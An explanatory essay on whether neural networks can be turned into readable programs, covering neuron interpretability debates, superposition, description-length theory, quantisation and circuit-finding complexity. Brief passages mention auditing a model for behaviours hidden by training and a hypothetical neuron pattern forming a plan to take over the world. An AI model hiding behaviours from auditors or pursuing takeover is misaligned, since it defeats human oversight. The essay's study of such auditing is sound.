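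Under the new interpretation, the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours and says the pattern became obvious in about five seconds. A revision of the essay on 30 October qualified the claim, saying that the neuron does still detect cats and cars and that the V is what they have in common. The rule "respond to V shapes" could therefore fully replace the neuron only if the neuron responds to a V on a cat as it does to any other V.

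*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also respond to unrelated things without any superposition. Suppose concept A raises two neurons by 1 each, while concept B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but their sum depends only on A and their difference only on B. The network has stored two concepts in two neurons, so it represents no more concepts than it has neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to establish superposition.

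The 2020 work also offered a circuit as evidence. A car feature seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons, as if it were stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The retraining experiments are stronger evidence than either rereading. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements adopted since 2014, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into several neurons for specific kinds in larger versions. If a shortage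 of neurons causes unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest versions should have had the most sharing of this kind.

### Auditing a language model

Cammarata then turned to language models, including Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. A neuron in a recent language model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can be positive or negative. The neuron scales a fixed vector by this product and adds the result to the vector that the layers share. A negative product moves the shared vector in the opposite direction from a positive one, so the audit treats each sign as a separate "pole" with its own function.

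Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job branches during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to seemingly random strings in web addresses, which turned out to be encoded words containing "pr".

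News reports compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically. The two figures come from different models and use different standards. A recheck of GPT-2 XL is more informative. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The standards still differ, because the 2023 project scored an explanation by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activity, which is harder than recognising a main theme.

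### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

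His complaint about looseness is a stronger objection to extracting an algorithm than to Cammarata's view of superposition. If the dispute is over whether networks mix concepts arbitrarily, it is enough that "diy" and "do it yourself" are related. But a program that replaced the neuron would need a condition for each phrase and a record of how strongly the neuron responds to it.

Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on the activation threshold. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks more specific to someone who ignores weak responses. Considering only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. The essay treats the exact score as unimportant, which is reasonable for deciding how to study a network. But a program that replaces the network has to choose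 a threshold, because it must return a number for steam engines too.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of this judgement with measurement. It tests Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The weak activations together have little effect on the loss, which partly justifies leaving them out of a neuron's description.

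They also had AI agents describe what a neuron does and gave the description to a second language model, which acted as a judge. Using the description, the judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. New passages written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron token by token where the neuron was highly active. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, counting only damage that the test could repair.

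A story invented to tie together a random mixture would probably fail these tests, so they partly answer Nanda. But a description that passes may still be too inaccurate to replace its neuron in a program. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and its description wrongly predicts activity in 5% of the others, then 100,000 passages would produce 100 real activations and about 5,000 false alarms. A program made of such descriptions would also combine the errors from every neuron, whereas the simulations replaced only one neuron at a time. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

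The choice of text also matters. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the same tests run on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns that a model has to pick up from the prompt itself. The invented patterns bear directly on extraction, because a description such as "mentions Colorado" doesn't explain what the neuron contributes when the model works out a rule that appears nowhere in its training data.

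Other critics object that naming a model's parts falls far short of understanding it. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because someone can label most neurons in a sample without knowing how millions of them work together. Nanda has a similar worry. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, might be part of a plan to take over the world. Ordinary code has the same problem. The Collatz procedure takes only a few readable lines, but no one has proved that it reaches 1 from every positive integer.

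### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap's (2026) work for Anthropic, looks instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper).

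Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. This would help anyone extracting a program, because a variable could keep its name from one layer to the next.

"Add John" is a short description of what the "John" neuron does, but a program also has to state when to add it, which this way of counting leaves out. That condition is a list (a tool, an evangelist and perhaps many other Johns), and the simple output doesn't make the list any shorter. Shone and Dunlap's results on factual recall are similar. The facts were readable, since the neurons generally stood for concepts related to them, but they were also spread out, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

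Small sets of neurons can be enough for a narrow behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They also found that tracing a behaviour through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through the features of a sparse autoencoder, which removes much of the reason for building the autoencoder.

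Readable neurons are already useful, even without being rewritten as a program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

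### A million readable parts

Even if every neuron had one clear function, the resulting program could be enormous. Google's largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights and about 1.3 million neurons. At 20 words each, descriptions of all its neurons would total about 27 million words, or 270 books of 100,000 words each. A person could understand any single page, as with the handwritten ChatGPT that a LessWrong commenter imagined.

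As plain text, those books would take up roughly 300 times less storage than the weights, but most of this saving would disappear in a program that had to run on its own. "Active when the text is about Colorado" is short because it leaves out facts about Denver, the Rockies and the state's football team. In Goodfire's tests, another language model, with billions of weights of its own, supplied that knowledge. Without such a model, the program would have to spell out what counts as being about Colorado, which the network does with thousands of weights per neuron.

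Only some neurons matter for any one token, so a reader could follow a single prediction without reading all 270 books. But the number that matters grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%, the same rise as in Goodfire's experiment. The table shows the four families of models without separate experts.

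| Family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, so larger models are cleaner by that measure. But the number needed still rose, because larger models have so many more neurons. At one second per neuron, a person would take about 79 hours to go through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. Goodfire's original test left untouched the block of neurons that its model uses on every token. With that block included and all the neurons ranked together, the model needs 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same loss,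 up from 7.8%.

This fits Cammarata's report that larger models learn narrower neurons. One example in the essay is a neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of having bought a bargain that works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata thinks that size helps researchers, since narrow neurons are easier to recognise and each explanation constrains its neighbours. Size may make a network more readable, but this example suggests that it also makes the explicit algorithm longer, because a network with a separate neuron for that feeling is using its extra capacity to add entries rather than to find a rule that covers them.

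Dropping 92.2% of the activations would also save much less than 92.2% of the computation, because Tigges and colleagues had to calculate every activation to find the weakest ones. Each neuron has three lists of weights of equal length, two for calculating its activation and one for its output, so skipping the output for 92.2% of the neurons would save about 31% of the multiplications in those blocks. Saving more would require a way to predict, with little computation, which neurons will matter.

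### The connections between neurons

A program also has to specify how its parts affect one another. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons all write to the same vector of 5,376 numbers. That is about 250 neurons per number, so their contributions have to overlap.

The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the shared vector but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the shared vector needs compression much more, and that overlapping codes in both places would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If this is right, Cammarata can be correct about the neurons while superposition remains in the connections between them. A neuron that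 reads the shared vector would then also pick up traces of whatever overlaps with the information it needs, and an exact translation would have to include those traces.

Someone could try to write each neuron as a formula in terms of earlier neurons. For example, a "Colorado" neuron might be a weighted sum of neurons for Denver, the Rockies and so on. If 50 terms were enough for each of 1.3 million neurons, the program would have about 67 million terms, roughly 400 times fewer than the number of weights in the model. Nobody has shown that 50 terms would be enough in an ordinary model, where every neuron has thousands of connections, none with a weight of exactly zero.

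Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as they could while the model still did the task well, replacing each removed part with its average value.

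One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit begins with two neurons, one that is active for either kind of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find where the string opened and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. A programmer could write this as two variables and a lookup.

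Across the tasks tested, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The team also used a circuit to predict mistakes. In a task about nested lists, the model computed depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so a long enough list lowered the average and led to the wrong answer.

These are the most program-like circuits anyone has found in models trained on realistic text. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because GPUs are built to multiply full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. At a fixed model size, sparser weights made the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens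 of millions of nonzero weights. Like the Discrete Transformer, these networks show a way to do a task that may not be the way an existing model does it. Gao and colleagues have had only preliminary success in linking sparse models to ordinary ones.

In this case the more readable version is far slower, although RicG expected readable code to be faster than the network. Much of the slowdown comes from present hardware, and chips designed to handle scattered zeros could narrow the gap.

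### Code in place of attention heads

Another approach is to replace individual parts of a trained model with code and leave most of it unchanged. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does this for attention heads. Heads are a sensible place to begin because some follow rules that a programmer would recognise. A head that always attends to the previous token can be written in one line of code, and the lookup that continues repeated phrases takes about three.

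Even a complete set of programs for attention would leave most of the model's weights in place, including those of most of the million neurons. In a standard transformer layer, the query, key, value and output matrices hold a third of the weights, and the neurons hold the other two thirds. Programs that computed only where each head attends would replace just the query and key matrices, which hold a sixth.

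The time saved could be larger for long documents. In a text of 10,000 tokens, an ordinary head makes about 50 million comparisons because it compares each token with all the earlier ones, while code that looks one token back needs 10,000 lookups. Heads that depend on meaning are harder to replace. To connect "she" to the right person in a story, a program needs information about who the characters are and what they have been doing, which in a language model comes from the neurons.

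## How short a description of a capable predictor can be

Replacing every part of a large model with readable code could still leave an enormous program. Mathematicians have an exact measure of how short a program can be, and they have used it to prove that some predictors must be long. Nobody has proved this for real language models, but researchers have measured how much information the weights can hold and how far engineers can compress them.

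### The shortest program

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For example, the 20-character program `print("01" * 500000)` produces a million digits of 010101…. A program of a few lines can calculate the first million digits of π, even though they look patternless. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long objects, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

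No program can calculate this measure for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is over a billion bits. That short program would then have produced a string that only a very long program can produce, which is a contradiction. So we can show that something has a short description by writing one down, but we can rarely prove that no shorter one exists.

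### Predictors that can learn every simple sequence

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a narrower theorem than one commenter suggested in a LessWrong discussion that Steven Byrnes opened. The commenter argued that full interpretability was never possible, and took Legg's proof to mean that a system can predict complex sequences only by being equally complex.

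Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one, with unlimited time and memory. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

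The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts:

```
bits = []
while True:
    bits.append(1 - predict(bits))
    print(bits[-1])
```

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It starts by guessing 0, so the program prints 1. Now 1 is more common, so the predictor guesses 1 and the program prints 0. The digits are tied again, so it guesses 0 and the program prints 1. The sequence is 101010…, and this predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor would predict the alternating digits correctly, but the same four lines, run against that predictor, would print a different sequence that it gets entirely wrong.

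The program consists of the predictor plus fewer than 80 characters, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, this sequence can't be one of them, so its complexity must be more than n. Writing K for complexity and c for the small constant added by the extra lines:

n < K(opposite sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

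The predictor's complexity is therefore more than n − c. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits, finds one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts that program's next digit.

The theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, but a short predictor can learn particular sequences that are far more complex than it is. For example, a sequence that repeats a block of a billion random bits forever has a complexity of about a billion bits, but a short program can learn it by looking for a repeated block in the bits it has already read. The commenter's version of the theorem is wrong because a short learning algorithm can take in complexity from its data, as microgpt's 200 lines do on a small scale.

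Legg's predictors can reread the entire past before each guess, but a trained language model no longer has its training data and must keep what it needs in its weights. Legg's theorem applies to predictors that do their own learning, and it sets no minimum length for what a network has learned from a particular dataset.

The sequence in the proof is also constructed to defeat one particular predictor, which is not how people write text. Encrypted messages are the nearest everyday equivalent, since a short, fast program produces them and no practical predictor can guess them. Large language models are useful even though they can't predict such messages.

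Legg traces the difficulty to sequences that take extremely long to compute. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. For the 120th digit, the limit is about 10³⁶ steps, more than a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second could have completed since the Big Bang. Any sequence this predictor cannot learn is therefore practically impossible to generate. However, the predictor itself is impossibly slow. Legg notes that the main theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time, so every fast predictor fails to learn some sequence that can be generated quickly.

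Legg also shows that nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, once that complexity exceeds roughly 1,000 bits. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. That program would then be a description of the predictor, and it would be too short for a predictor that general. This rules out finding an extremely general predictor by proof. It doesn't affect Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which needs proofs only of specific properties, such as keeping intruders out.

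### What a weight can hold

Researchers can measure how much a network stores by training it on random data, because random data have a known information content and no patterns to exploit. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These details come to about 48 bits per person. Language models of many sizes learned about 2 bits per weight if they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if they saw it 100 times. The models could also use the facts to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

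Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation using random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits per string. A model that has memorised a string predicts its tokens confidently, so a compression program can use the model to store the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised. If a string takes only 104 bits with the model's help, the model has memorised 600 bits of it. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

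At that rate, 8 billion weights hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, compared with the 16 gigabytes they take up at the usual 16 bits each. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The number of bits a model can store per weight depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight for transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.0 bits per weight in small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model. Capacity can also differ from what a model learns in practice. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through the data.

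These numbers measure how much a network can store, and a trained network may store much less. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 227,000 weights of the network that learned modular addition could hold about 100 kilobytes, but the function it computes can be written in 13 characters. Text is more compressible than random strings but less compressible than arithmetic. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Models trained on more text than they could memorise stored less of each passage and predicted new text better, perhaps because storing what passages have in common takes less space than storing each one.

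Random facts set a minimum length for any program that must reproduce them. No program could answer every question about Allen-Zhu and Li's 20 million people with much less than 120 megabytes of stored information. Much everyday knowledge is similarly arbitrary, so a capable predictor that can't look things up has to be long. A core of reasoning methods separated from the facts could be far shorter, but no one has measured its minimum length.

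### Fewer bits per weight

Engineers shorten the description of a trained network by quantisation, which rounds its weights to a small set of values. A common method divides each row of a matrix into groups of 128 weights. With 2 bits per weight, each group has four allowed values. If they are −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.2. Each group also needs 18 bits to record the spacing and position of its values, which brings the total to 2.14 bits per weight.

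Language models lose very little performance when stored at about 4 bits per weight. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B takes up 3.9 gibibytes instead of 12.6 and matches the original's average score of 64.9% on eight standard tests. Perplexity, a more sensitive measure, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. According to *QAM-W* (2026), the best 4-bit method raises this model's perplexity by 1.3%.

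At 2 bits the method matters much more. In *BitShare*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) found that a standard method made Llama 3 8B's perplexity 6.4 times higher. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes 2-bit models that recalled no facts and mostly produced common tokens such as "the" and full stops. But the best 2-bit methods in *QAM-W* raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity by only 17% to 19%. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) credits much of this kind of advantage to rotating the weights before rounding them, and to codebooks, which are lists of allowed combinations for several weights at once. So 2 bits can be enough to keep most of a model's ability, and the collapse is due more to crude rounding than to a lack of space.

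*ThinkBit* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a version that uses just over 1 bit per weight:

| Test | 16-bit, 16.4 GB | 1-bit, 1.16 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 77.8% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 73.0% | 57.8% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 96.9% | 71.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.2% | 12.6% |

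A file 14 times smaller keeps most of the easier skills but loses most of the ability to solve competition problems. Small errors may build up over a long solution. If a solution has 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time reaches a correct answer 90% of the time, but one that gets each step right 98% of the time does so only 13% of the time. *ThinkBit*'s low-bit version, which was trained further to adapt to the rounding, scored 92.2% on MATH-500 and 46.9% on AIME.

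These results don't mean that the original weights contained only 1 or 2 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, packed with random facts, lost no capacity when their weights were rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. Ordinary models may survive 4-bit rounding better because they aren't filled to capacity, or because standard tests rarely cover the obscure facts that rounding destroys.

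Pruning saves space by setting weights to zero, but some of that space is needed to record which weights remain. SparseGPT, a method from 2023, can remove about half of a very large model's weights with little loss of accuracy. Recording which half remains takes up to 1 bit per original weight. If the remaining weights use 4 bits each, the average is therefore 2 + 1 = 3 bits per original weight instead of 2. In the sparsest of the readable transformers that OpenAI trained, only one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, and recording the position of each nonzero weight would take about 11 bits.

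OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest the company ran in 2026, in which entrants had to fit their training code and compressed weights together into 16 megabytes and train the model in ten minutes on eight GPUs. More than 1,000 people took part over eight weeks. The starting model could compress unseen web text to 1.22 bits per byte, and the best verified entry reached about 1.06, or 13% of the text's original size. Quantisation and a little explicit code both helped. One entrant wrote a rule that turned capital letters into separate markers, so the network didn't have to learn "The" and "the" as unrelated tokens. But the entries that OpenAI highlighted for setting records all relied on trained networks.

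Quantisation and pruning give upper limits on the length of a model's description, but the compressed model is still a table of learned numbers. These limits do not rule out a different kind of program that is thousands of times shorter, but they are not evidence that one exists.

### The cost of finding a shorter version

Even if a shorter program exists, someone has to find it. Computer scientists study a simplified version of this search with logic circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) defines the Minimum Circuit Size Problem as deciding whether a circuit with at most s gates can produce a given table of yes-or-no answers, one for every possible input. Trying every circuit is infeasible, since a circuit with just 10 inputs and 20 AND or OR gates can be wired in about 10⁵⁰ ways.

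Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, explain that a much faster method for measuring circuit size is unlikely to exist because it would rule out pseudorandom functions, on which modern encryption depends. Like the cipher that could fill a million-entry table, a pseudorandom function produces a table that a small circuit can compute, while a table of coin flips almost certainly has no small circuit. An efficient method for measuring circuit size would therefore tell the two tables apart, which no efficient test should be able to do.

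This is strong evidence that the problem is hard, but not a proof. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also efficiently solve many other problems that have resisted efficient solution for decades. As of March 2026, researchers didn't know whether finding the minimum circuit size is NP-hard. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) proves a related result for circuits that can also consult a fixed source of random answers. Researchers have also proved that the problem is NP-hard when some answers are missing from the table. That version is closer to extraction, because nobody can record a large network's answer to every input.

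A network's weights provide more information than a table, but extracting an algorithm from them is still hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied networks with ordinary layers and no attention. They defined a circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when everything else is removed. They proved that finding a circuit of at most a given size is NP-hard, even if it has to match the network on only one input. The problem remains intractable for networks with only a few layers, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size unless standard complexity assumptions are false.

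Finding a small circuit that works for all inputs is even harder than finding one that works for a single input. We can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs may require going through an exponential number of cases. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why some circuits match a network on the tested examples but fail on others.

Some less ambitious searches are easy. We can remove neurons one after another until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works, and at least one of its neurons is essential, though many others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated tool works in much this way, so the circuits it finds are useful but not guaranteed to be small. It is also easy to find neurons that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another, so naming a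 network's neurons is a much easier computational problem than finding its smallest mechanism.

These worst-case results mean that no efficient method works on every network, but the networks people actually train could be much easier. Training is a good precedent, because finding the best weights is also NP-hard in general, even for some networks with three neurons, yet training by small adjustments usually works well. Huang and colleagues reduced a transformer that had learned its task tidily to three lines of code. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but say that the evidence so far is against it, since existing tools often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large.

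### Short and slow, long and fast

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the shortest program might be as impractical as AIXI. Legg's predictor for all quickly generated sequences is short but extremely slow. After reading 50 digits, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each. One prediction therefore takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or 160,000 years on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second.

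Some trained networks also have very short descriptions of this slow kind. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself, so the rules of Go, the training code and the initial random numbers, which a short program can generate, would be enough to recreate its weights. But anyone using this description would have to repeat the whole training run before making a move. This approach doesn't shorten a language model, because the description would have to include the training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text, hundreds of times the size of the weights.

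*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that Kolmogorov complexity assumes unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. This measure is more relevant to replacing a network, because a description is useful only if someone has enough computing power to run it.

Engineers can also use extra computation to shorten a model's description on a smaller scale. One entry in OpenAI's contest ran two of its layers more than once, which added computation without adding a full set of weights for each extra pass. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 1-bit version of a model with 27 billion weights solved 19.2% of the problems in a hard programming test on the first attempt, while the 16-bit version solved 26.7%. When both could make 50 attempts and run the resulting programs to choose an answer, they scored 63.4% and 67.0%,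 so the extra computation closed about half of the gap.

A longer description can also reduce the computation needed per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less factual knowledge per weight than ordinary models, while using only 8.8% of their weights for each token. To hold the same facts as an ordinary model, such a model would need 1.3 times as many weights but would use about a ninth as many per token.

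Quantisation is an exception, because it often makes a model both shorter and faster. As Ren and colleagues explain, a computer serving only a few users spends most of its time reading weights from memory. If the memory supplies a terabyte a second, reading 8 billion weights takes 16 milliseconds per token at 16 bits each and 4 milliseconds at 4 bits. Restricting weights to −1, 0 and 1 can also reduce the computation needed. But a more elaborate format can take longer to unpack. Ren and colleagues cite a method that improves 2-bit models by giving some groups of weights more bits than others, but generates text 20% to 27% more slowly than a simpler format.

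## Where written programs beat networks and where they fail

Contests between written programs and networks help show which tasks have a program good enough to replace a network, which limits on description length don't. Handwritten rules competed with networks for decades at chess and common sense, and AI systems now write programs too, sometimes as a network's weights.

### Chess and common sense

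Stockfish, an open-source chess engine first released in 2008, finds its moves by search. Explicit code tries sequences of moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the resulting positions. For twelve years people wrote this function by hand. It added up points for pieces, king safety, advanced pawns and many other features, and volunteers' computers tested proposed changes in huge numbers of games. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, evaluated most positions with a small neural network instead. Its developers reported that, against the previous version, it won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. In February 2024, version 16.1 dropped the handwritten function entirely.

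The first of these networks had about 10 million weights, nearly all of them in its first layer. Each input to that layer stands for one piece on one square, combined with the position of a king, so most moves change only two or three of the inputs in use. When a knight moves, the engine updates a stored total by subtracting the weights for the old square and adding the weights for the new one. This takes much less work than recomputing the layer, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

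Stockfish's neural network judges chess positions better than its handwritten rules did, but the network still works inside a handwritten search. The developers trained the first network on scores that Stockfish calculated by searching with its handwritten evaluation function. They used slow explicit code to train a fast network, whereas extraction aims to turn a network into explicit code.

Cyc did worse. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down as logical statements, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1986 he expected it to need about 250,000 rules, but by 2017 it had about 25 million rules and facts. A well-known early failure suggests why the number kept growing. Cyc was given a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. It had a rule that people have no electrical parts, and it treated Fred and the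 razor as one object, so it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Its editors could add a rule about things people hold, but they would then need another for pacemakers or hearing aids.

Cyc, a system of hand-written common-sense rules, could show the logical steps behind an answer, and companies used it for some specialised work, but language models overtook it at understanding ordinary text. Perhaps common sense has no workable set of rules, or perhaps the people writing the rules were too few and too slow. Writing rules by hand couldn't show which explanation was right. With an AI that writes code much faster than people do, researchers can at least test whether labour was the problem.

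### A network written without training

According to Hindustan Times, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post on 2 November 2026 about weight-space programming, their term for having an AI write the weights of other networks. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the rules and source code of simple video games and asked it for the weights of a network that plays them. Astra had to answer in a single reply, without running any code or training anything.

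In Breakout, one of the games, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Astra's network of 20,486 weights scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a network by trial and error to take actions that lead to higher scores.

A team at the Alan Turing Institute in London tried to reproduce the results in a three-day sprint. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 514, 550 and 307 for three new Breakout networks from Astra. The team also asked Astra for networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Those networks averaged 515. The network Astra had written for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra was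 evidently working from the code it was given rather than recalling a network from its training data.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the original scores for all three games. The table shows them next to the averages from the Turing Institute's replication.

| Game | Written network, original | Written network, replication | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
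| Breakout | 517 | 457 | 16 | 25 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 6 | 89 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 26 | 55 |

After 500 million training steps, PPO beat the written networks on Seaquest and roughly matched them on Asterix. Even the huge gap on Breakout is probably due to PPO being poorly trained. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a carefully tuned version of PPO scored 679 on the same miniature Breakout, although that study may have used a different scoring method. The results show that Astra can write a working network, but they are weak evidence that writing a network works better than training one.

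### The plan inside the network

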